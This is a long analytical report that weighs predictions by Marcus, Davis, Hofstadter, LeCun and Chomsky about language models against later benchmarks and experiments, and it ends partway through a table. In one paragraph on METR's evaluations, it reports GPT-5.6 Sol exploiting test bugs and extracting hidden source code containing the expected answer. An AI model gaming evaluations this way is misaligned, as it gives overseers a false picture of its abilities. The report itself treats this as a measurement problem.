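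Alexander saw a cycle in which a new model appears, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails, a larger model of the same kind does those tasks within a year or two, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. He therefore expected size alone to fix most such errors. He did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence, since one could keep improving ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, in response to complaints without making it really intelligent. He argued that none of the published failures had identified what the models lacked.

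Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by running the whole list, now 80 prompts, on text-davinci-002, then the current version of GPT-3. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and eight flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, compared with 45% two years earlier. They agreed that the answers had become much less bizarre. They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have found the cases where GPT-3 had got worse, and there were some. For example, GPT-3 was asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, and it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

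They are right about the selection, and they understate the problem. If chance decides some of the answers, re-running only the failures will produce some successes even on an unchanged model. Their own count is also weak, because they graded the answers themselves and graded strictly. They marked one answer about eating soup without a spoon as a failure, though their note called it "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork". Other failures were beyond dispute. One prompt describes a photograph of five artists, including Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph dated from 1928 or later, when it should have concluded that no such photograph could exist.

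Neither re-run isolates the effect of size. OpenAI had also trained the newer version to follow instructions, and that training alone could explain why fewer of its stories wandered.

Marcus and Davis's broader answer was that new errors keep appearing. Developers improve the average of whatever they measure, but nobody checks that every problem one version solves stays solved in the next. Davis published new errors the same month in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). Most of the answers in it are wrong, but he says he cherry-picked somewhat for failure and left out about ten correct answers to one story. New errors do keep appearing, but this is hard to score as a prediction, because anyone who asks enough questions can find an error in any system, including a person. It can be tested only if someone chooses the kind of question in advance and measures how often errors occur.

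### Had OpenAI patched the published questions?

By 2022 the questions had been on the web for up to two years, so the newer model might have learned the answers there. Alternatively, OpenAI's staff might have added corrections by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* raised this suspicion in March 2022. GPT-3 had earlier invented various explanations for a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. When asked again later, it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation.

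The sameness of the answers is weaker evidence of patching than it looks, because Davis and Marcus found that the 2022 version's answers varied much less in general, even at a high temperature. When they and Alexander each tried a prompt about a lawyer who has only a bathing suit to wear to court, the first 15 words of the two answers were almost identical. Nobody would have written that answer as a correction, because it had the lawyer wear the bathing suit and suggested how to excuse it.

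Alexander also tried a similar new example alongside each GPT-2 prompt and reported no sign of answers added by hand, though he did not print the new examples. The best evidence against wholesale patching is probably Davis and Marcus's own finding that the model still failed 40% of their list, which had been public since 2020.

### Why a failed prompt is weak evidence

The most likely continuation of a prompt is not always the true answer to the question the tester has in mind. In Alexander's re-run, the newer GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had marked that answer wrong for GPT-2, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. But Americans rarely tell one another that they speak fluent English, so someone who starts a sentence this way probably means another language. When Alexander wrote instead that if someone grew up in Trenton,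 "their first language is most likely", GPT-3 continued with "English".

He had the same experience with a prompt about keys left in a pub. The model put the keys in the narrator's purse when the prompt was a first-person story, but correctly answered that they were on the table in the bar when it was a question followed by "A:". *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong post, used a prompt telling GPT-3 that it was speaking for Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 then answered Marcus's earlier questions well.

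Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who experimented widely with GPT-3 in 2020, concluded that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A correct answer shows knowledge if the model could not have copied or guessed it, but a wrong answer may result from missing knowledge, a misleading prompt or an unlucky sample.

The rule needs a limit, because otherwise no claim of ability could be refuted. Someone who tries fifty wordings will sometimes get a right answer by luck or reveal the answer in the prompt. The remedy is to choose a prompt first and then test it on questions that weren't used to choose it. The rule also doesn't help ordinary users, who don't know the answer and so can't tell which wording produced it. Marcus and Davis's complaint about trust still holds even if each of their questions has some wording that works.

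### Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge

In June 2022, *The Economist* published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay by the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. It lists nine questions that Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3, along with the answers. Asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-3 answered 13 October 2017. It also said that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into an infinite number of parts. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He wrote that there were no concepts behind them, only a vast amount of absorbed text.

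The LessWrong user rictic soon replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*. Rictic wrote a new prompt telling text-davinci-002 to answer "yo be real" to any nonsense in a series of questions. Rictic then flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be a real one or one of Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions, and published the only attempt, in which the model reliably told the two kinds apart.

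Commenters suggested that GPT-3 may have failed originally because it continues whatever text it is given. If Hofstadter and Bender asked their questions in a single session, GPT-3's first absurd answer became part of the text it had to continue. A text in which someone seriously answers one absurd question probably goes on in the same way, so GPT-3 would have kept responding as if every question had an answer.

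Another commenter reasonably objected that the new prompt had made the task far easier. Suppose that only one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense, and that announcing nonsense raises the expected share to one in three. A reader who starts from one in three needs evidence eight times as likely with a nonsense question as with a sensible one to become 80% sure that a question is nonsense. Starting from one in 10,000, the reader needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely. Crude clues, such as how seldom "Obama" and "prime number" occur together, could provide the factor of eight, but it would be hard to reach 40,000 without knowing what Egypt and bridges are.

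Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he tested it with new questions that were unusual but made sense. He added a third answer option, "I don't know", and gave three worked examples. When he asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 answered "yo be real". It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license. It also predicted a solar eclipse over Buffalo on both 7 and 8 April 2024, though only the second date was right. Davis judged that the model did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

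The new prompt showed that GPT-3 had some ability to recognize nonsense, which Hofstadter's questions alone had seemed to rule out, but Davis showed that this ability was inconsistent. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months later, and one commenter reported that it handled all of the questions correctly without a special prompt. The verdict on GPT-3's failure to notice absurd questions is therefore "held for a time". Hofstadter had allowed that networks combining language with vision, hearing and action might one day recognize absurd inputs, but ChatGPT handled these with text alone. His statement that there were no concepts behind the answers is "not a prediction", and neither is his view that machine consciousness was at least decades away, which he asked readers not to hold him to.

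About a year later, Hofstadter publicly changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a LessWrong discussion of a 2023 interview, quotes him as completely surprised that "deep thinking" could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He had long linked thought to loops. Several readers pointed out that generating text one token at a time is itself a kind of loop. Hofstadter now thought the human mind was less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books, and that AI might make humanity a very small phenomenon by comparison. He found this terrifying and said he thought about it every day.

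Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it looked. In a 2019 book, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, describes him telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He also admitted there that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, having guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would beat every human player unless it had general intelligence. It is rare for someone to withdraw so much of a well-known deflationary account they wrote, though his change of mind is not a test result.

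### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further than Hofstadter in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*). He said that a machine trained on text, however powerful, would "never" learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. Everybody knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it.

LeCun thought that learning to fill in gaps was the best route to intelligence anyone had proposed. When Fridman suggested that filling in missing words is "just statistics", LeCun called such discussions pointless and said that intelligence might well be statistics of a particular kind. But he wanted machines to learn from video, as babies learn from watching the world, and he said that the best systems of the day had less common sense than a house cat.

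Chatbots now answer the table question correctly, including ones trained only on text. But the example has been famous since 2022, so they may have memorized the answer. Marcus and Davis's list, which is older than the interview, provides better evidence. Given a story in which someone stirred lemonade with a cookie, the 2020 version of GPT-3, a pure language model, wrote that the cookie crumbled and made the lemonade cloudy. When someone stirred hot coffee with a pen, it wrote that the pen started to melt. Few texts, if any, describe stirring lemonade with a cookie, but many describe cookies going soft in milk, and a model can combine what it has learned from many texts about similar cases.

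LeCun overlooked that text can imply a rule without stating it. People have often written about trays, trains and cups of tea on tables that somebody bumps into, and those sentences make sense only if objects move with what they stand on, even if nobody had ever written that rule down. This report rates his prediction about the table as "failed".

LeCun restated the general argument with figures two years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). He estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which gives a four-year-old about 10¹⁵ bytes. That is 50 times the text used to train a large model, which comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes and would take a person 170,000 years to read. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner can get from them. Most of what the eye receives changes little from one second to the next, whereas people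 write down mainly what they thought worth noticing. The figures support a weaker claim, that people learn things from sight that are hard to learn from text.

### Easy questions in November 2026

Marcus and Davis recommended building a proper benchmark instead of reusing their list. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did roughly that in *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper from Google, testing 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. They chose starting questions that were simple to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong, and built each into a family of four related prompts. They have published only about a fifth of the prompts, which limits contamination. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture with no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

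The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the related prompts in a family, their average dropped to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Much of that drop would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower score is still the one that matters to someone who relies on the model all day.

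The single-try scores support Alexander's view. Later models of the same family answer nearly all of a set of easy questions that researchers selected partly because failures would be embarrassing. But size alone can't be credited for the improvement, since the developers also added images, human ratings and long training on checkable tasks. The verdict on Marcus and Davis's examples, as evidence of what language models could not do, is "held for a time". The verdict on their warning about trust is "held", in the weaker form that even the best models still sometimes fail at things a child can do, with no reliable sign of when they will.

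Most of the remaining errors are unlike the grape juice one. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, and longer reasoning helped far less there than on text. Harder visual tests show much larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine, while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) had eight models try 2,876 visual questions three times each, and every model got the same 16% of questions wrong on all three tries. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model on others, including colour perception.

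This partly supports LeCun, who said in 2022 that nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to learn about the visual world just by watching video. But the models that miscount coffee mugs were trained on enormous numbers of pictures, so a lack of images cannot be the whole explanation. They are also better at the everyday physics he expected text to leave out than at counting the mugs.

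## Accumulating errors and planning ahead

A model that is right 97% of the time gets a hundred answers in a row right less than 5% of the time. In March 2023, LeCun used this arithmetic as a general argument against language models in a debate at New York University, on a slide about why he thought autoregressive language models were doomed. He also posted the argument on Twitter. Autoregressive models, which include GPT-3, ChatGPT and their successors, write one token at a time and add each new token to the input for the next.

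### The formula and its premises

A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), reproduces the posts. LeCun defines e as the probability that "any generated token exits the tree of 'correct' answers", so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He adds that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require equally fluent models that are not autoregressive.

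| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.0043% | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |

A thousand tokens is a page or two of English. By this formula, a model that goes wrong once in a thousand tokens would write a page or two without an error about a third of the time, and would almost never finish a long piece of work without one. To have an even chance of writing 10,000 correct tokens, it could go wrong only about once in 14,000 tokens.

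The formula assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts that the formula follows from these premises but finds that dropping any of them loosens the result, often dramatically. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Fridman asked in reply whether a model might correct itself.

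Independence is the least important of the three. If e is the chance of an error at each token, given that everything before it is right, then the chance of a flawless answer is the product of (1 − e) over all the tokens, however later errors depend on earlier ones. But e does have to stay the same from token to token and from answer to answer, and there is little reason to expect that. Most tokens in an answer are easy. If only 20 tokens in a thousand have a real chance of being wrong, and that chance is 1% each, the whole answer is right 82% of the time. Errors may also cluster in particular answers. If a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong overall, but all the errors fall in the 10% of its answers that deal with facts it hasn't learned, the other 90% are flawless, however long they are.

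Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as a correct answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the argument for a task with exactly one right response, which the model must match token by token, so recovery is impossible by definition. Few real tasks are this strict. A model can write that its last step was wrong and go on to the right result, and an agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the code. Autoregression doesn't rule out these corrections, because they are just more tokens.

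A model still has to learn to correct its mistakes, and ordinary text is poor training because people usually fix their mistakes before they publish. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, lets a model practise on its own mistakes. Without such training or some outside check, reviewing an answer can make it worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider its answer can spoil a correct one.

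### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from LeCun's assumptions and draws a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. The more accurate model would score less than one point higher on a test of single steps, yet it could finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

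They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering directly, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, so the rate must have risen after the first turn.

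To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to control what share of them were wrong. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and making the models larger did not fix this. The likely explanation is next-token prediction, since a text that already contains many wrong totals will probably contain more. The same tendency may explain why GPT-3 kept answering Hofstadter's absurd questions once it had answered one. This result partly supports LeCun's argument. For models that answer directly, errors accumulate faster than his formula assumes, because e grows after each mistake.

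Reasoning models did not have this problem. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3 was about as accurate at turn 100 whether its earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The score counted only whether the model correctly added the new number to its existing total, so a model could score well without repairing earlier errors. The written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to produce right answers instead of likely continuations, or the model may have had less to imitate because the software removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation. Telling other models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

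In a final test, each model received many words at once and had to give the total with at least 80% accuracy. No model that answered directly could handle more than six words. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5 made at most about one unrepaired error per 10,000 steps. The task is easier than most long ones, since a model can add up the numbers in separate groups. Still, Sinha and colleagues conclude that when models start a long puzzle correctly but later fail, the cause is often a mistake in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to reason.

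### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on more realistic tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate how the agent's chance of success varies with the time the task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

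LeCun's argument fitted the agents of early 2025 quite well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that they had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. But the length of task that agents could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3, according to Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They credited the growth mainly to greater reliability, logical reasoning, tool use and the ability to adapt to mistakes, the last of which LeCun's formula leaves out.

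GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March thought that was much too low. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

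When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same basic agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs where it cheated as failures, about 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

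In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An agent writes far more than 10,000 tokens during a task of that size. If one token in a thousand led to an error that the agent couldn't repair, it would almost never succeed.

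Critics have disputed nearly every part of this measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

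Critics also question whether the tasks represent real work. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had only 14 tasks in a crucial range of lengths, and that most tested skills that AI companies deliberately train. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI had found internally and 41 times Google's. These are strong reasons not to read "a working week" as a week of an employee's job. They are a much weaker defence of LeCun's formula, because even the shorter tasks take many steps.

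*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) asks whether something like LeCun's formula might still hold for whole tasks, with an agent equally likely to fail in each minute the task would take a human. If so, the horizon for 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the horizon for 50%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 20 and 55 minutes, a close ratio of 36%. This support is weaker than it appears, though, because METR (2026) cautions that it reads both horizons off a single two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements.

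Repeated runs are evidence against the idea that chance slips explain most failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore depended on the task, as one would expect if it lacked a skill the task required.

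The formula is most useful as a warning about high reliability. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, which would take many more tasks to measure. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. The shorter limit may matter more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

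### Planning beyond the next word

People often combine the worry about accumulating errors with a different claim, that a program which predicts the next word cannot plan any further ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this confuses how a model writes with how it learns. Any process that produces text, even one that plans everything in advance, has some probability of producing each next token given the ones before, so a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce it. But training on next tokens doesn't always produce such a predictor, and they built a simple task on which it fails to.

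The task is to find a path on a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a centre. The model receives the links in random order, along with the starting point at the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. For example, the links might be 13→42, 7→88, 88→5 and 7→13, with 7 as the start and 42 as the goal. The answer is 7, 13, 42. From the start, both 13 and 88 look possible, but working backwards from 42 leaves only one choice at each step, first 13 and then 7.

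Standard training makes this easy problem hard to learn. When the model learns to predict each point on the path, it is given the correct earlier points. To predict 42, it only needs to find the link that starts with 13, so it can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan name this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. On longer arms, the model can fill in every point this way except the first one after the start.

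Only that first choice requires planning, and by then it is very hard to learn. The model would have to trace the whole arm backwards internally before writing anything, and training doesn't reward it for tracing only part of the arm correctly. If it had ten candidate operations for each of five stages, it would have to find the one working combination among 100,000. Without the shortcut, the later points on the path would have helped it learn the stages separately.

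Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 of these maps, including a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. With five arms, they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

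Even small models solved the task once they were trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start. They still predicted one token at a time, but they could work out each point from the one before. Hiding the correct earlier points during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the map alone, also worked on some of the easier maps. The result shows a weakness in next-token training when the hardest decision comes first and the training text doesn't show how to make it. It doesn't apply to a reasoning model that can trace the path backwards in writing before it answers.

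It also doesn't show that language models in general fail to plan. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet. The line, about a man who sees a carrot, ended in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to choose words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They examined its features (patterns in its activations that correspond to particular concepts) and found that the one for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. To test whether this feature affected the line, they suppressed it at that point, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added the feature for "green" instead, the model wrote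 a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

The key evidence is the change in the rest of the line, which shows that the model was choosing earlier words to suit the last one. When the researchers added planned words to a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method captures only part of what the model computes and may have missed some.

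*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* suggests that a model's strategies exist only within the computation for one token and vanish before the next. But in the rhyme experiment, changing the planned word at the line break, the only place where the change worked, altered words much later in the line. This is possible because the computation for each new token can use the results of computation at earlier positions as well as the words themselves. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the finding as contrary to the view that models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. The claim that a next-word predictor cannot plan beyond the next word is rated "failed", although the plan covered only one line of verse.

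### Which part of LeCun's argument failed

LeCun has not withdrawn the argument. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said in the 2024 interview that autoregressive models were useful but "missing essential components" for human-level intelligence. The news site PPC Land reports that at a New York University seminar in September 2025 he again called them doomed and said they are not controllable and cannot be made factual. His proposed alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels.

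LeCun's formula is correct arithmetic, but on its own it is not a prediction. As a description of the models of 2023, which mostly answered without long reasoning, it held for a time, and their errors grew even faster than he assumed. His claim that a solution would require abandoning autoregression failed. Reasoning models and agents still write one token at a time, yet they finish tasks far longer than the formula would allow at any plausible constant rate of unrepairable errors. He was wrong to treat errors as permanent, and then to apply the result to systems trained with rewards for reaching the right final answer. His statement that training cannot eliminate errors entirely has held, but it is also true of people.

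LeCun could still reply that much of the correction comes from outside the model. Agents learn from failed tests that their code is wrong, and the large teams of agents that now work on mathematics get similar feedback from proof checkers. Progress has been weaker where no such check exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures may come from poor judgment rather than accumulated errors, but they suggest that an agent's ability to recover from a mistake depends heavily on getting some signal that it has made one.

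## Chomsky's claim about impossible languages

LeCun objected to the way language models write. In the same month, March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected to the way they learn. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in The New York Times, described ChatGPT as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" that answers by "a kind of super-autocomplete". They granted that such programs could help with programming or suggest rhymes, but thought that their defects were "ineradicable". Three of their claims can be tested:

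- The programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".
- They can describe and predict but not explain. They might say that an apple will fall if you let go of it, but not that it would have stayed put without gravity.
- They may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something.

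The claim about impossible languages is unusual among deflationary claims because it credits the models with an ability that people lack. If it is true, models learn differently from children, but that doesn't show which tasks they will fail. The essay nevertheless says that the models' predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". No test could settle what counts as superficial, so the verdict on that remark is "not a prediction".

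### Rules that count words

Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on the languages they can acquire. An impossible language violates those constraints, and the usual example is one with a rule that counts words. Hunter explains the idea with English questions in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024). You can turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving the third word to the front, but doing the same to "The dog in the corner will bark" gives "In the dog the corner will bark?" English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, however many words come before it. Natural languages are full of rules that depend on how words group into phrases, but linguists know of no rule that works only by counting.

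To make an impossible version of English, turn the ending of "cleans" into a separate marker, S, and put it exactly four words after the verb:

- "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".
- "He cleans it with a big red broom" becomes "He clean it with a big S red broom".

In the second sentence, the marker lands in the middle of a phrase that it has nothing to do with.

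The claim that people cannot acquire such a language is a hypothesis. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that it would be deeply unethical to expose children only to an impossible language, so the evidence comes partly from short experiments with adults. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that adults in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Supporters of universal grammar cite the same experiment for a different result, that people used different brain regions for possible and impossible rules.

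### Training GPT-2 on scrambled English

The only experimental evidence the essay linked to was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, which used recurrent networks, an older type of language model. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran a broader test in *Mission* (2024). They took a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child hears and altered every sentence by a fixed procedure. Some versions shuffled the words, some reversed all or part of each sentence, and some moved verb markers to positions set by counting. They then trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version and compared them with models trained on ordinary or nearly ordinary English.

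Their main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by a shuffle that reordered all sentences of the same length in the same way. Shuffling within small groups of tokens gave lower perplexity, and the smaller the group, the lower it was. Reversed sentences were much closer to English, and moving the markers made very little difference.

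Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at the markers separately. The control model, which had learned to put them right after the verb, predicted them better throughout training than the models that had to count, though those models did learn their rule. All the models used the same internal method to track whether the subject was singular or plural, but the control model learned it sooner. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help to predict one another are close together, as they usually are in real languages. They call this property information locality.

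### Disputes over the result

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replied that the hardest versions were poor tests. Randomly shuffled sentences have no order to learn, and the length-based shuffle amounts to a separate arbitrary language for each sentence length. Any learner would find those harder than English. GPT-2 learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English, and Bowers and Mitchell take this as support for Chomsky. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, answer that every altered version was harder than English. Both descriptions are accurate, but the differences in difficulty were smallest for the rules that linguists find most interesting.

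A more serious objection, from Hunter, is that GPT-2 may have had trouble with distance rather than counting, since the control language puts the marker next to the verb and the counting language puts it four words away. A fair comparison needs a marker whose distance from the verb depends on phrases. For example, a rule that puts the marker after the object gives "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", where the counting rule gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". The later studies described here did not make this comparison.

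In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on the same sentences in 12 languages and on scrambled versions of each. In 11 of the languages, the natural version had the lowest average perplexity at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. However, natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 to predict than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. So GPT-2 could mostly distinguish a language from its own scrambled versions, but it could not distinguish possible languages in general from impossible ones.

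Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no consistent preference for human languages. They applied six alterations to nine languages, and the natural version was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what coin tosses would give. This count doesn't reflect the size of each difference, and some of the alterations were mild, such as swapping only the first and third tokens of each sentence. Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which they admit could have changed the outcome. They argue, reasonably, that a real preference for human languages shouldn't depend on such details.

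But the results seem to depend on the details of the experiment. Kallini and colleagues found a small disadvantage for fully reversed sentences, while Ziv and colleagues found no advantage for the natural order in seven of nine languages. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 finished with more than twice the loss on reversed text as on natural text, although the researchers had expected no difference.

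*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested the locality explanation with artificial languages of six symbols. In each language, the nearest few symbols gave no information about the next one, so a model had to look further back. GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on all of them, but it generally took longer when it had to look further. This suggests that, at least for very simple languages, locality affects how fast a model learns but not how well it eventually performs.

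Most of these studies used GPT-2, but *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
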